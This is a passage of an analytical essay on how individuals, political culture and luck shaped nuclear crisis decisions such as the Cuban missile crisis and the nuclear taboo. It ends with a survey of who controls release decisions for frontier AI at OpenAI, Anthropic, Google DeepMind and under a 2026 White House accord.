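Good training alone cannot explain these cases. The officers who shot down Anderson's U-2 were doing what they had practised. Petrov's technical training helped him doubt the computer, but he thought military training would have led his colleagues to believe it.

Character is a better explanation for Arkhipov, who by most accounts stayed calm when his captain, Savitsky, did not. But the navy that put Arkhipov on B-59 had also chosen Savitsky to command it, and people who tell these stories naturally pick the officers who stayed calm. Perroots did not claim that his character would have led him to give the same advice if he had known more.

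These cases are therefore better evidence that some officers happened to use their discretion well than that the system reliably produced good judgement. Chance was not the only factor, because Arkhipov had rank and a clear view of the American ships, and Petrov understood the satellites' weaknesses. But the generals in Cuba used their discretion to shoot down a plane while Khrushchev was trying to negotiate, which left Kennedy to decide against retaliating.

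## How far public opinion and political culture reached the decision

Most Americans could not have influenced Kennedy during the first week of the missile crisis, because they did not know about the missiles until he went on television on 22 October. Public opinion could have affected the choice between a blockade and an air strike only through what Kennedy and his advisers believed about it.

There is still a good case that political culture mattered in those private deliberations. Voters and parties had chosen the president, and they rarely choose someone with very unusual views on war. Kennedy and his advisers also shared many of their country's norms, so some options may have seemed shameful or absurd to them even if nobody mentioned the public. And they expected Congress and the voters to punish them if they looked weak.

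Leaders' secret decisions help show whether they avoid an option because they hold a norm against it or because they fear punishment. A leader who only fears punishment should take the option once he is confident that nobody will find out, whereas one who holds the norm should still avoid it.

### The elections of November 1962

Congressional elections were due on 6 November, and Kennedy had reason to worry about them. Glaeser points out that Kennedy had won the presidency narrowly, failed at the Bay of Pigs, looked weak at a summit with Khrushchev in June 1961 and then seen the Berlin Wall go up. From August 1962 Republicans attacked him for letting Soviet weapons into Cuba. Senator Kenneth Keating of New York claimed in September that the Soviets were building offensive capabilities there, and the administration denied it until Kennedy announced the blockade. His critics also got Congress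 to authorise force against Cuba in advance, hoping to push him into acting.

McNamara told Kennedy's advisory group that he saw no military problem in the Soviet missiles in Cuba. "This is a domestic political problem," he said. Ignoring the missiles would have meant breaking Kennedy's September promise to act, a few weeks before the midterm elections.

On the eve of the blockade, Robert Kennedy told his brother that Congress would have impeached him if he had done nothing. "I would have been impeached," the president agreed, and he guessed that Congress would have moved right after the election. The exchange is good evidence of how the brothers saw Congress, but weaker evidence of why the president acted, because he had chosen the blockade days earlier. Robert Kennedy was the one who raised impeachment, and just before that the president had given a different reason for acting, that if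 the Soviets got away with this in Cuba they would try something elsewhere. The brothers may also have been reassuring each other, after a frightening decision, that there had been no choice.

Kennedy faced the pressure on 22 October, when he briefed congressional leaders shortly before his broadcast. Richard Russell, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, wanted an invasion. So did Fulbright, who had opposed the Bay of Pigs landing the year before but thought a blockade was more dangerous than an invasion because it meant confronting Soviet ships. Both men belonged to Kennedy's party, and neither had had ExComm's week to think. Kennedy went ahead with the blockade, but he might have had to choose a more violent option if he had needed their consent.

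Glaeser traces this pressure to both parties' habit, since 1946, of competing to sound more anticommunist. Republicans accused Truman of having "lost China" after Mao's victory in 1949. In 1960 Kennedy blamed Eisenhower and Nixon for losing Cuba and for letting the Soviet Union get ahead in missiles, and he kept making the missile charge after the Defense Department had told him it was false. Two years later he was afraid of an electorate whose fears he had helped stir up. Because politicians were shaping the culture as well as responding to it, it is difficult to treat public opinion as a separate cause.

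Glaeser argues that, because of these pressures, the United States would probably have invaded Cuba if Khrushchev had refused to back down. He may be right that doing nothing was politically impossible, but his prediction of an invasion is less convincing, because Kennedy spent 27 October looking hard for a way to avoid one.

Khrushchev's behavior also suggests that leaders can face this kind of pressure without elections. He had no voters to answer to, yet he too wanted to look like the winner of the crisis, and he raised his demands when he thought he could. Kennedy had to worry about an upcoming election, but unelected leaders also have rivals who can use a humiliation against them.

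### Why the trade had to stay secret

Kennedy thought removing the Jupiters from Turkey was a fair trade, but he would promise it only in private. Glaeser sees the secrecy as a sign of strong domestic pressure, since everyone agreed that the Jupiters were obsolete and the United States could have settled its problems with Turkey.

When Bundy and others warned about the missile trade, they were concerned about NATO governments rather than American voters. But concern for NATO does not easily explain why Robert Kennedy feared for his own career if the trade became public, or why the president let Stevenson take the blame for proposing it. According to Glaeser, Schlesinger twice asked the president to defend Stevenson publicly. The president did not, and wrote to Stevenson that he had not known about the article attacking him, although one of its writers, a friend of his, had shown it to him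 before publication.

Kennedy therefore seems to have acted out of fear of punishment. If he had believed a president must never bargain under a Soviet threat, he would have refused the trade in private as well. His advisers were more divided, although some came to accept the trade on Rusk's condition that it stay secret.

Domestic politics pushed Kennedy towards risk in October 1962, and secrecy let him reduce that risk by making a concession. Glaeser finds it ironic that accountability to voters ruled out options that served their most basic interest, staying alive. But nobody had asked the voters, and many might have accepted the trade if Kennedy had told them the alternative was bombing Cuba. Hiding the bargain also left them believing that firmness alone had worked, which must have made the next compromise harder to defend.

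### The nuclear taboo

Nobody in ExComm seriously proposed to begin with a nuclear strike on Cuba. This is weak evidence of a norm against nuclear weapons, because American conventional forces in the Caribbean were so superior that the United States did not need nuclear weapons there. Wars that the United States was failing to win, against opponents that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, are a better test.

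Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist at Brown University, built her theory of the nuclear taboo largely on wars such as Korea and Vietnam, where fear of nuclear retaliation does not explain very well why the United States held back. She uses "taboo" to mean a norm that people feel as a prohibition, so that they do not simply weigh costs and benefits each time. *Atomic responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025) reports her finding that American leaders were acutely aware of the public opposition to nuclear use that grew after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that this was one of the main things that restrained them. She told Washington Monthly that the most important restraint on using nuclear weapons today is that "we think of them as different from conventional weapons."

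T. V. Paul, another political scientist, describes a tradition of non-use rather than a taboo. In his account, leaders hold back because using the bomb would ruin their country's reputation, and every time they hold back they strengthen the precedent. As the stakes rise, a tradition should give way once the military gain exceeds the damage to reputation, but a taboo should hold for longer.

Eisenhower's record partly supports both theories. The minutes of a National Security Council meeting in March 1953 show that he and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" surrounding atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed. They would hardly have said so if the taboo had no force. But they treated it as an obstacle that other people had created, which fits fear of disapproval better than a prohibition they felt themselves. If Eisenhower really called the bombs "those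 awful things" a year later, he may have come to feel some of that prohibition himself.

Polls about Hiroshima seemed to show that the nuclear taboo had spread. War on the Rocks compares answers to the same question from 1945 and 2015. In 1945, 53.5% of Americans supported dropping both bombs, another 22.7% wished Truman had quickly dropped many more, and only 4.5% opposed using any. By 2015, support for dropping both had fallen to 28.5%, hardly anybody wanted more, and 14.4% opposed using any. Another 31.6% would have preferred to demonstrate the bomb first, up from 13.8%. These changes are large, but the people polled in 2015 could easily condemn a bombing from seventy years earlier because the war it ended wasn't theirs.

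### What the survey experiments found

Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, gave Americans a present-day scenario in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in Syria and the United States could destroy the site with either nuclear or conventional missiles. About a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to succeed, and about half did when the conventional strike was only half as likely to succeed. Press and colleagues concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and thinks mostly about whether they will work. Respondents who opposed the nuclear strike worried mainly about setting a precedent that others might follow against the United States or its allies.

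In July 2015 Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked a representative sample of Americans about a choice much closer to Truman's. In the scenario, as Stanford News (2017) describes it, Iran attacks an American warship, Congress declares war, and the president can either send troops to march on Tehran or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. The invasion would kill about 20,000 Americans. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) found that a majority put American troops and victory ahead of Iranian civilians. According to Sagan's figures, reported in The Harvard Crimson (2017), 60% supported a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and almost 60% approved of one that would kill two million.

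Sagan concluded that the public was unlikely to seriously constrain a president considering using nuclear weapons in a war. That seems right for a war like the one he described. But it is easier to approve of what a president has done than to want him to do it, and the approval figures partly measure willingness to support a leader in wartime.

Later experiments found less support for a nuclear strike. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) surveyed 2,957 American adults in autumn 2024, using versions of the same Iranian war scenario that varied how many American soldiers would die if the ground war continued. The bomb would kill 100,000 civilians in some versions and two million in others. About 70% of all preferences were for continuing the ground war. Support for the smaller strike rose from 13.8% when the scenario gave no figure for American deaths to 50% when it gave 40,000, while support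 for the larger strike rose from 14.8% to 35.9%.

Even with twice as many American lives at stake as in the 2015 survey, no more than half of the respondents wanted to use the bomb. The two samples are not strictly comparable, because the newer one consisted of paid online volunteers, split almost evenly between Democrats and Republicans. The result is still fairly strong evidence against a strict taboo, since more than one in five respondents preferred to kill at least 100,000 civilians when only 100 American soldiers were at risk.

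The list of options also affected the answers. Some respondents first chose between the ground war and a nuclear strike that would kill two million people, then learned that striking a different target would kill 100,000. Support for some kind of nuclear strike rose from 27.6% to 40% because 169 people switched from the ground war to the less deadly strike, which one of them called "kind of like a bargain." Overall support barely changed among respondents who saw the less deadly strike first. Anyone drafting options for a president could therefore make a limited nuclear strike look moderate by listing it beside a much deadlier one, even without intending to mislead.

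Americans were also divided on the question. The smaller strike had the support of 43.5% of Republicans and 20.6% of Democrats. This gap almost vanished among people with similar attitudes to punishment, which the researchers measured with questions about topics such as the death penalty and whether some people deserve to suffer. In the most punitive group, about 47% of each party supported the strike, though the group included only 45 Democrats. Women were more likely than men to support the bomb in every version that gave a number for American deaths, but less likely when no number was given. If candidates resemble their voters, which party wins an election could affect how willing the president is to use nuclear weapons, but the study did not include any candidates.

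Other researchers have found that support depends heavily on what people read first. In studies that Smetana and colleagues review, Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reduced support for bombing the Iranian city by reminding respondents of the ethical and legal rules against attacking civilians. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells reduced support for nuclear use by vividly describing the aftermath of a nuclear explosion. David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Jiyoung Ko found low support in the United States, Japan and South Korea for nuclear strikes on North Korea, even in retaliation. Sagan and Valentino later found that attitudes shift with the arguments people read in press reports, according to CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*.

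People also answer general questions differently than specific ones. UMass Amherst reports that 83% of Americans in a survey by its Human Security Lab said it should never be legal to launch another nuclear strike on an area where civilians live. Many people evidently support that rule until following it would cause American soldiers to die. A real crisis would be more like the specific question than the general one, but it would also bring frightening news coverage, which might make people more cautious. During the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025, the share of Americans with military training who wanted the president to keep sole authority over nuclear weapons fell by ten percentage points, according to UMass Amherst.

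All these surveys measure what ordinary people say they want, but ordinary people do not decide whether to use nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Shibboleths* calls the evidence impressive but argues that the theory behind it is too weak to explain why countries have not used them. A norm could be weak among the public but strong among the few dozen people who advise presidents.

### Officials compared with the public

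Reid Pauly looked for a norm against using nuclear weapons in the declassified records of war games that American policymakers, some of them very senior, played during the Cold War. In a 2018 article, he reported that the players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, whereas the public is willing to use them in surveys. The players knew that nobody would die, so they could have been more reckless than in real life. But they were also playing in front of colleagues and superiors, and an officer who uses nuclear weapons too eagerly in a game may damage his career. The games were still closer to real group decisions than surveys are, because the players argued with one another and had to deal with the consequences of their earlier moves.

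In a 2022 reanalysis, Kertzer pooled 162 experimental treatments that researchers had tested on both political elites and the public, and found that the two groups usually responded similarly. Where their opinions on foreign policy differed, much of the gap came from demographics, such as the higher share of university-educated men among elites, rather than from expertise.

The two findings are compatible. Pauly's is about how willing officials are to use nuclear weapons to begin with, and Kertzer's is about how much new information changes their views. Officials could start out much more reluctant than voters and still become more willing for the same reasons voters do. Surveys of the public would then be a poor guide to how likely nuclear use is, but a fairly good guide to what would make it more likely.

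Smetana and colleagues directly tested whether public opinion moves officials. They asked 103 members of the British parliament and 826 American and British government employees in policy jobs to imagine advising their president or prime minister. In the scenario, Iran had killed about 4,700 of their country's troops in missile strikes that included nerve gas. The leader could respond with nuclear weapons, which were likely to destroy Iran's chemical stockpile, or with conventional missiles, which had only a moderate chance of doing so. Some participants read that 81% of the public supported a nuclear response, and others read that 81% opposed it. A third of the government employees read nothing about the public's views.

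| Participants | Likely to advise a nuclear strike when the public opposed it | Likely to advise it when the public supported it |
|---|---|---|
| US government employees | 34% | 57% |
| UK government employees | 26% | 42% |
| UK parliamentarians | 19% | 35% |

The effect among the parliamentarians just missed statistical significance, probably because there were so few of them. Its size is similar to what other researchers have found for conventional force. Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo, for example, found a difference of 16 percentage points among members of the Israeli parliament considering strikes on Lebanon.

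Public opinion had less effect when North Korea had already used nuclear weapons, raising support for a nuclear reply by only 9 to 11 points. Only the result for British government employees was statistically significant. Officials may think that voters matter less once another country has broken the norm against using nuclear weapons, or the military situation may leave officials less freedom to consider politics.

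These results are the best experimental evidence that public opinion influences advisers on nuclear use, but they probably exaggerate its effect in a crisis. The researchers tested a very large swing in opinion, from 81% against to 81% in favour, and told participants exactly what the public thought, whereas Kennedy had to guess. Even under these conditions, public opinion did not determine what many participants would advise. A third of the American employees were likely to advise a nuclear strike that the public strongly opposed, and nearly two-thirds of the parliamentarians were not likely to advise one that it strongly supported.

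The British participants were less willing than the Americans to support nuclear use, whichever poll they read. Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino had also found less public support for nuclear use in Britain than in the United States, France or Israel. This similarity between participants and publics is what one would expect if officials share their country's norms, and few other findings compare political cultures directly. But Smetana and colleagues offer other explanations, such as Britain's smaller arsenal and America's longer hostility with Iran.

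There is very little comparable evidence about AI. In *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a small pilot study, participants imagined being the American president and learning that a Chinese AI system had begun rapidly improving itself. Their advisers unanimously recommended an immediate military strike, and 38% of those who read the scenario authorised it. That was about eight people, all from a Telegram channel for readers of LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss the dangers of AI. Their answers are almost no evidence of how voters or officials would choose.

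### What culture fixed and what it left open

In October 1962, American political culture largely set the goal of getting Soviet missiles out of Cuba. Probably no plausible president would have openly accepted them after promising not to. Nixon, who nearly beat Kennedy in 1960, would have faced the same voters with a longer anticommunist record to live up to. Political culture also made a public deal over American missiles in Turkey very risky politically, although perhaps less so than Kennedy feared.

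Public opinion and political culture left open how to get the missiles out of Cuba. Congress and the voters would probably have supported an air strike, an invasion or a blockade, at least at first, and the choice among these might have determined whether there was a nuclear war. They also could not object to a concession they knew nothing about. The decision group had a good deal of freedom on the choices that most affected whether millions of people would die, so it mattered that Kennedy wanted a bargain when most of his advisers did not.

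Culture explains more about how nuclear decisions changed over the years. In 1945 no senior American official seems to have asked whether to use the bomb at all. Eight years later Eisenhower and Dulles were complaining about a taboo on using it. New personnel do not explain this change very well, because Eisenhower and Dulles were hardly more squeamish about the bomb than Stimson, who had worried about killing civilians. Public revulsion after Hiroshima had probably made it harder to propose using the bomb in a limited war, whoever was in office, though the Soviet bomb had also given American officials a reason to be careful.

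The taboo on nuclear weapons has probably made their use in a small war unlikely, but the surveys give little reason to expect the public to uphold it if tens of thousands of American soldiers were about to die. Many voters would then accept a nuclear strike, and some would demand one. Restraint would depend mostly on the president and the advisers he had chosen.

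## How much the outcomes owe to individuals and how much to luck

Robert Kennedy called ExComm's dozen senior advisers some of the ablest people in the country, but wrote that if any of half a dozen of them had been president during the missile crisis, the world would very likely have been plunged into a catastrophic war. Dobbs quotes the remark and agrees that the outcome could have been very different under another president. But he also argues that the greatest danger came from accidents and misunderstandings that neither John Kennedy nor Khrushchev controlled. If he is right, war was avoided partly by luck.

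Nobody can rerun the Cuban missile crisis with Johnson or Nixon as president, and there are few similar cases to compare it with. Bennett, in *Historical Case Study*, counts twelve cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons, seriously contemplated using them or might have considered it. None ended in a war between nuclear powers, and a bad enough war might have left nobody to study it. Bennett therefore recommends also studying close calls, episodes in which nuclear use did not happen but is thought to have been a real possibility.

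### Measuring individuals and culture in the same units

The effect of an individual can be written as a difference in the probability of war between two plausible holders of the post, with everything else the same:

individual effect = P(war | leader B) − P(war | leader A)

The effect of political culture takes the same form:

culture effect = P(war | culture 2) − P(war | culture 1)

These invented figures give the chance of war in one crisis.

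| | Cautious leader | Bold leader |
|---|---|---|
| Restrained public | 5% | 20% |
| Warlike public | 7% | 22% |

Replacing the cautious leader with the bold one adds 15 percentage points to the risk with either public, while replacing the restrained public adds only two points if the leader stays the same. On these figures, culture has little effect on the risk once the crisis has begun.

But suppose culture also affects who gets the job. The restrained public picks the cautious leader nine times out of ten, and the warlike public picks him only twice in ten:

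restrained public: 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%

warlike public: 0.2 × 7% + 0.8 × 22% = 19%

The table hasn't changed, but culture now makes a difference of 12.5 points, while the leader still makes a difference of 15. The two effects overlap, so it makes no sense to add them up or ask what percentage of the outcome was due to each. In 1960 American voters split almost evenly between Kennedy and Nixon, so culture did little to determine which of them would face Khrushchev.

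Luck is the variation in outcomes that remains when the leader, the culture and the situation are held fixed. Even the cautious leader with the restrained public ends up at war one time in twenty.

Robert Kennedy's claim was about an individual effect, and it depends on several steps. An adviser who became president would have had to order the attack he had recommended, the Soviets would have had to fight back, and the fighting would have had to spread. If each step had a 60% chance, given the one before, the chance of a catastrophic war was

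0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, or about 22%

That would be a terrible risk, but it is well short of "very likely". Dobbs thinks it is impossible to know how Khrushchev would have reacted to an air strike. He might have accepted the humiliation or retaliated in Berlin, and his officers in Cuba might have fired their tactical weapons regardless of Moscow's orders. The advisers might also have become more careful if the final decision had been theirs. John Kennedy himself wanted to bomb the missiles on the first day.

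### Asking experts what else could have happened

Nobody can observe the alternatives, so estimates of them depend on judgement, and experts' judgements depend on the question they are asked. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow found that experts who were strongly committed to a general theory, and who disliked loose ends, were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way. Someone convinced that nuclear deterrence works, for example, has little reason to think that the missile crisis nearly ended in war.

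Tetlock and Lebow also asked experts to go back through the missile crisis day by day and answer two questions. The first was when some kind of peaceful ending had become inevitable, and how likely it had been on each earlier day. The second was when all the more violent endings had become impossible, and how likely those had been on each earlier day. The two questions are equivalent, because the chances of peace and of violence on any given day must add up to 100%.

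Some of the experts estimated the probability of each kind of violent ending separately, according to whether the fighting would have stayed in the Caribbean, how many people it would have killed and whether it would have been nuclear. This raised their estimates. Their probabilities for the violent endings added up to more than other experts gave to violence as a single possibility, and to more than 100% when the chance of peace was included.

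In an invented example, an expert gives peace a 70% chance, which leaves 30% for violence. Asked about particular violent endings, he gives 15% to a skirmish at sea, 12% to a war over Cuba, 10% to a conventional war that spreads to Europe and 8% to a nuclear war. Each figure seems modest, but they add up to 45%, which brings the total with peace to 115%. Thinking about a particular ending brings to mind ways it could have come about, and he had not thought of them all when asked about "violence" in general.

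An inconsistent total shows that at least one figure is wrong, but not which one. The expert may have overestimated the chance of violent endings after picturing them, or he may have been too sure of peace beforehand. A history of near disasters is likely to raise readers' estimates of that chance in the same way, and a history of successful deterrence is likely to lower them.

### What the participants thought

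Participants in the Cuban missile crisis disagreed widely about how close it came to war. According to Sorensen, Kennedy later put the odds that the Soviets would go all the way to war at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Bundy wrote in 1988 that the risk of nuclear war might have been as large as one in 100, which he still considered much too high. Taylor said he had never worried much about the final outcome, because the United States was so much stronger.

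Some of the gap arises because Kennedy was talking about war and Bundy about nuclear war. None of the three knew about the tactical nuclear warheads in Cuba when he gave his view, so they may have put the risk too low. On the other hand, on 24 October Kennedy believed that the navy was about to stop Soviet ships carrying missiles. Dobbs found that Khrushchev had turned those ships around over a day earlier and that they were more than 500 miles from the American ships, so the famous "eyeball to eyeball" confrontation at sea never took place.

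### How little survival proves

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 does not settle how much the outcomes owe to individuals and how much to luck. A count of the crises helps show why. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the London institute Chatham House, lists thirteen incidents of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002. Four of them date from October and November 1962, and counting those as one crisis leaves ten.

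Suppose each crisis independently carried a chance *p* of nuclear war. The chance of getting through *n* of them without a war is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The usual 95% limit is the value of *p* at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If ten crises pass without nuclear war, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of war per crisis is 26%. For twenty crises, it is 14%. If every crisis had carried a one in four chance of nuclear war, the world would have been very lucky to survive ten of them, but the record doesn't rule that out.

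The record is also compatible with almost no risk. The chance of getting through ten crises without war is 90% if each carries a 1% risk of war, and 48% if each carries a 7% risk. The absence of war therefore favours the lower figure by less than two to one, which should hardly change the mind of anyone with good reasons to believe the higher one.

The crises were not fully independent. Kennedy and Khrushchev set up the hotline because of what had gone wrong in 1962, so later crises may have been safer than earlier ones. Averaging over all ten could then hide a much higher risk in the first. If several crises shared the same flaw, the ten also count as fewer than ten separate tests.

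A clean record is even less useful for checking small risks. Lewis and colleagues report that in 1955 a US Army office proposed accepting a one in 125 chance, apparently per year, of an atomic bomb going off by accident in the United States. At that rate, the country would still have had a 57% chance of going 70 years without such an explosion.

The calculation is also biased because only survivors can do it. If 1,000 worlds like this one each went through ten crises, with a 26% chance of war in each crisis, about 50 would avoid war and 950 would not. If a war left only one in ten of the people who might have studied the question, the 950 worlds that had a war would contain as many researchers as 95 undamaged ones. So 50 out of every 145 researchers, or 34%, would look back on a record without war. Accounting for this raises the chance of seeing such a record from 5% to 34%, and the 95% upper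 limit on the risk of war per crisis from 26% to 41%. If a war left no survivors, every researcher would see a record without war whatever the risk, so the record would set no limit.

Philosophers disagree about whether survival can be evidence that the danger was low, given that only survivors can ask. In an example from John Leslie, a man faces a firing squad and every marksman misses. He could not wonder about it if they had hit him, but he can still reasonably suspect that they missed on purpose. By the same logic, survival is some evidence that the danger was low. The objection about survivors also has little force for smaller disasters. If one nuclear weapon had been fired at a warship, nearly everyone would have lived to record it, and that hasn't happened either. So the record is better evidence about limited nuclear use than about full-scale nuclear war.

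### The dispute over close calls

Scholars study close calls because there have been too few nuclear wars to learn from, but they disagree about how close those calls were. Lewis and colleagues conclude that the risk of inadvertent nuclear use has been higher than most people thought, and that individuals have several times prevented it, often by disobeying protocol. Their list covers cases in which misjudgement or misperception nearly led to nuclear use. It leaves out accidents with the weapons and the Berlin crisis of 1961, where they think deliberate strategy drove the escalation.

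Benoît Pelopidas argues in *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017) that overconfidence in leaders' ability to control nuclear crises is itself dangerous, and that France has some of the clearest examples of this overconfidence. Martin Sherwin's history of the Cuban missile crisis, *Gambling with Armageddon* (2020), also gives luck much of the credit for avoiding nuclear war, along with Kennedy's restraint.

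In *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017), Bruno Tertrais reviews several dozen alleged crises and technical incidents and argues that none came close to nuclear use. He credits human prudence and well-designed safeguards rather than luck. The historian Francis Gavin is less confident, but he is also suspicious of alarm. In *How Dangerous?* (2020), he writes that the last real threat of thermonuclear war was arguably the Cuban missile crisis, though he also thinks nobody really knows why there has been no such war.

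Tertrais has the better case on some of the technical failures. In November 1979 a training tape made American warning computers show a Soviet attack, and in June 1980 a faulty chip did much the same. Both incidents are on the Chatham House list, but each time officers checked the warning against satellite and radar data, found no sign of an attack and stood down. Several more things would have had to go wrong before anyone fired a missile.

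His case is weaker for October 1962, when forces were in the field and communications were poor. Bernstein adds two incidents to those involving submarines and spy planes. American commanders announced their move to DEFCON 2, one step short of readiness for war, over open radio channels, and a test missile took off from California during the crisis. Soviet officers could have taken either as a sign of an American first strike. Neither Kennedy nor his closest advisers controlled these events. Bernstein found that the advisers had barely discussed the possibility of a catastrophic error, so it is hard to credit them with preventing one.

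Part of the disagreement is about what "close" means. Tertrais mainly considers how many more steps an explosion would have required, and Pelopidas whether the people in charge controlled what prevented one. An incident can be several steps from war and still end because of something nobody planned.

Participants had their own reasons for preferring luck or skill as the explanation. Dean Acheson had advised an air strike in 1962, and in 1969 he attributed Kennedy's success with the blockade to "plain dumb luck". Kennedy's aides preferred to credit skill, and Dobbs thinks this did real damage. Clark Clifford, who succeeded McNamara as secretary of defense, wrote that the architects of the Vietnam War had been "deeply influenced by the lessons of the Cuban missile crisis." They expected North Vietnam to back down under measured pressure, as Khrushchev had. According to Bernstein, McNamara eventually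 concluded the opposite, that nobody can manage such crises and leaders must avoid them.

### Evidence that could separate luck from skill

The number of independent safeguards left when a close call ended helps show how much the outcome owed to luck. The system was working if a false alarm would still have had to get past two radar stations and a sceptical general, but luck played a large part if one tired officer was the last safeguard and a different officer might easily have been on duty. This is why historians argue over whose permission B-59's captain needed, and whether a colleague of Petrov's would have passed on the alarm.

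American ships also hunted the other three Soviet submarines near Cuba, and none of those submarines' captains fired a nuclear torpedo. That suggests restraint was normal among captains in that position, but the sample is tiny. By the same formula as before, no launches from four boats is compatible with a launch risk of up to 53% per boat.

War games could provide a larger sample. Researchers could run one crisis many times, with several people each playing the president more than once. Differences between the players' average results would measure the individual effect, and differences between runs with the same player would measure luck. But no lives would be at stake, just as none were in the games Pauly studied, and the players would recognise the crisis the second time.

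Avoiding an unknown danger can show a kind of skill if the leader avoided it for a reason that would have worked again. Kennedy did not know that troops invading Cuba might face tactical nuclear weapons, so in one sense he was lucky to avoid them. But he held back partly because he expected a war to bring surprises, and a leader who allows for dangers he can't identify will avoid more of them than one who doesn't.

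Most of this evidence depends on records that governments have not released. Lewis and colleagues contrast nuclear weapons with airlines, which investigate accidents publicly and act on the findings. They warn that there may be many more cases than their thirteen. Little is known about China or North Korea, and Britain and the United States may look more accident-prone simply because they have disclosed more. Dobbs estimated in 2008 that even in the United States, the public could see less than half of the records on the missile crisis. Despite three years of requests, the air force released nothing about the U-2 that strayed over the Soviet Union. The official history of the pilot's unit leaves out the detour and describes his mission as "100 percent successful".

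## Who takes the comparable decisions about AI

The people who decide about advanced AI have released nothing like the Kennedy tapes available to historians, so outsiders depend mostly on what the companies publish about themselves and what reporters learn from insiders. Company policies set out who is supposed to make decisions, but a handful of episodes since 2023 are better evidence of who actually makes them.

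### OpenAI

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, sets out its rules for releasing models in its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews a model's safeguards and recommends releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening its safeguards. "OpenAI Leadership" can reject the recommendation and, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, makes the final decision. An appendix to the framework defines leadership as the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates, so one person can overrule the advisory group.

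Only OpenAI's board can overrule its chief executive. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and OpenAI (2025) said in its update for the Paris AI summit that the committee could delay a release over safety concerns.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two danger levels. A model with "High" capability could make existing ways of causing severe harm worse, and needs safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could create new ways of causing such harm, and needs safeguards while it is still in development. Only the second rule could stop training. But a forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk but would now consider releasing a critical-risk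 model if a rival had already released a similar one, which means the company can loosen its own limit in response to a competitor.

Two later documents also leave executives considerable discretion. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with laws in California and the European Union. Under it, the company will not release a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. OpenAI itself decides, by "a holistic judgment", whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and it "may" ask outside experts for advice. The board of its Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for EU purposes.

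OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a safety review that a model must pass before employees can use it, and another before the public can. Staff "may" take the results to the Safety Advisory Group, whose recommendation was a regular step in the 2025 framework. This could just be loose wording, but whether executives can skip the group matters to anyone relying on it as a check.

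### Anthropic

At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in October 2024 required the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a "responsible scaling officer" to decide together whether safeguards were good enough to go ahead. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

More details came out when Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October in preparation for selling shares to the public. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance investors' interests against a public purpose. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic's seven founders share one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and each founder still at the company has one vote on how to use it. If the founders decide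 by simple majority, four people can outvote all the other shareholders on those matters.

However, the trust, not the founders, elects and removes a majority of the directors. It is meant to have five independent trustees. The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, so it would have to act through those directors. That might work in a long disagreement about the company's direction, but it is a slow way to stop a release planned for next week.

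The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, doubts that the trust would win even a long disagreement. He reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body." The board also has a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists the committee's two members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither made his career in AI research, so they presumably rely on Anthropic's own staff to tell them how dangerous a model is.

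### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, so its own leaders do not have final authority. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 left internal councils, such as DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and Google's Trust and Compliance Council, to approve safety plans for dangerous models. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its board rank above the councils. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, hold a majority of Alphabet's shareholder votes. Google has nothing like Anthropic's trust, and the framework gives nobody outside the company a veto.

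### The US government

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The executives were Pichai, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and several others attended but did not sign.

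Each company is supposed to have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of independent directors that receives the reports.

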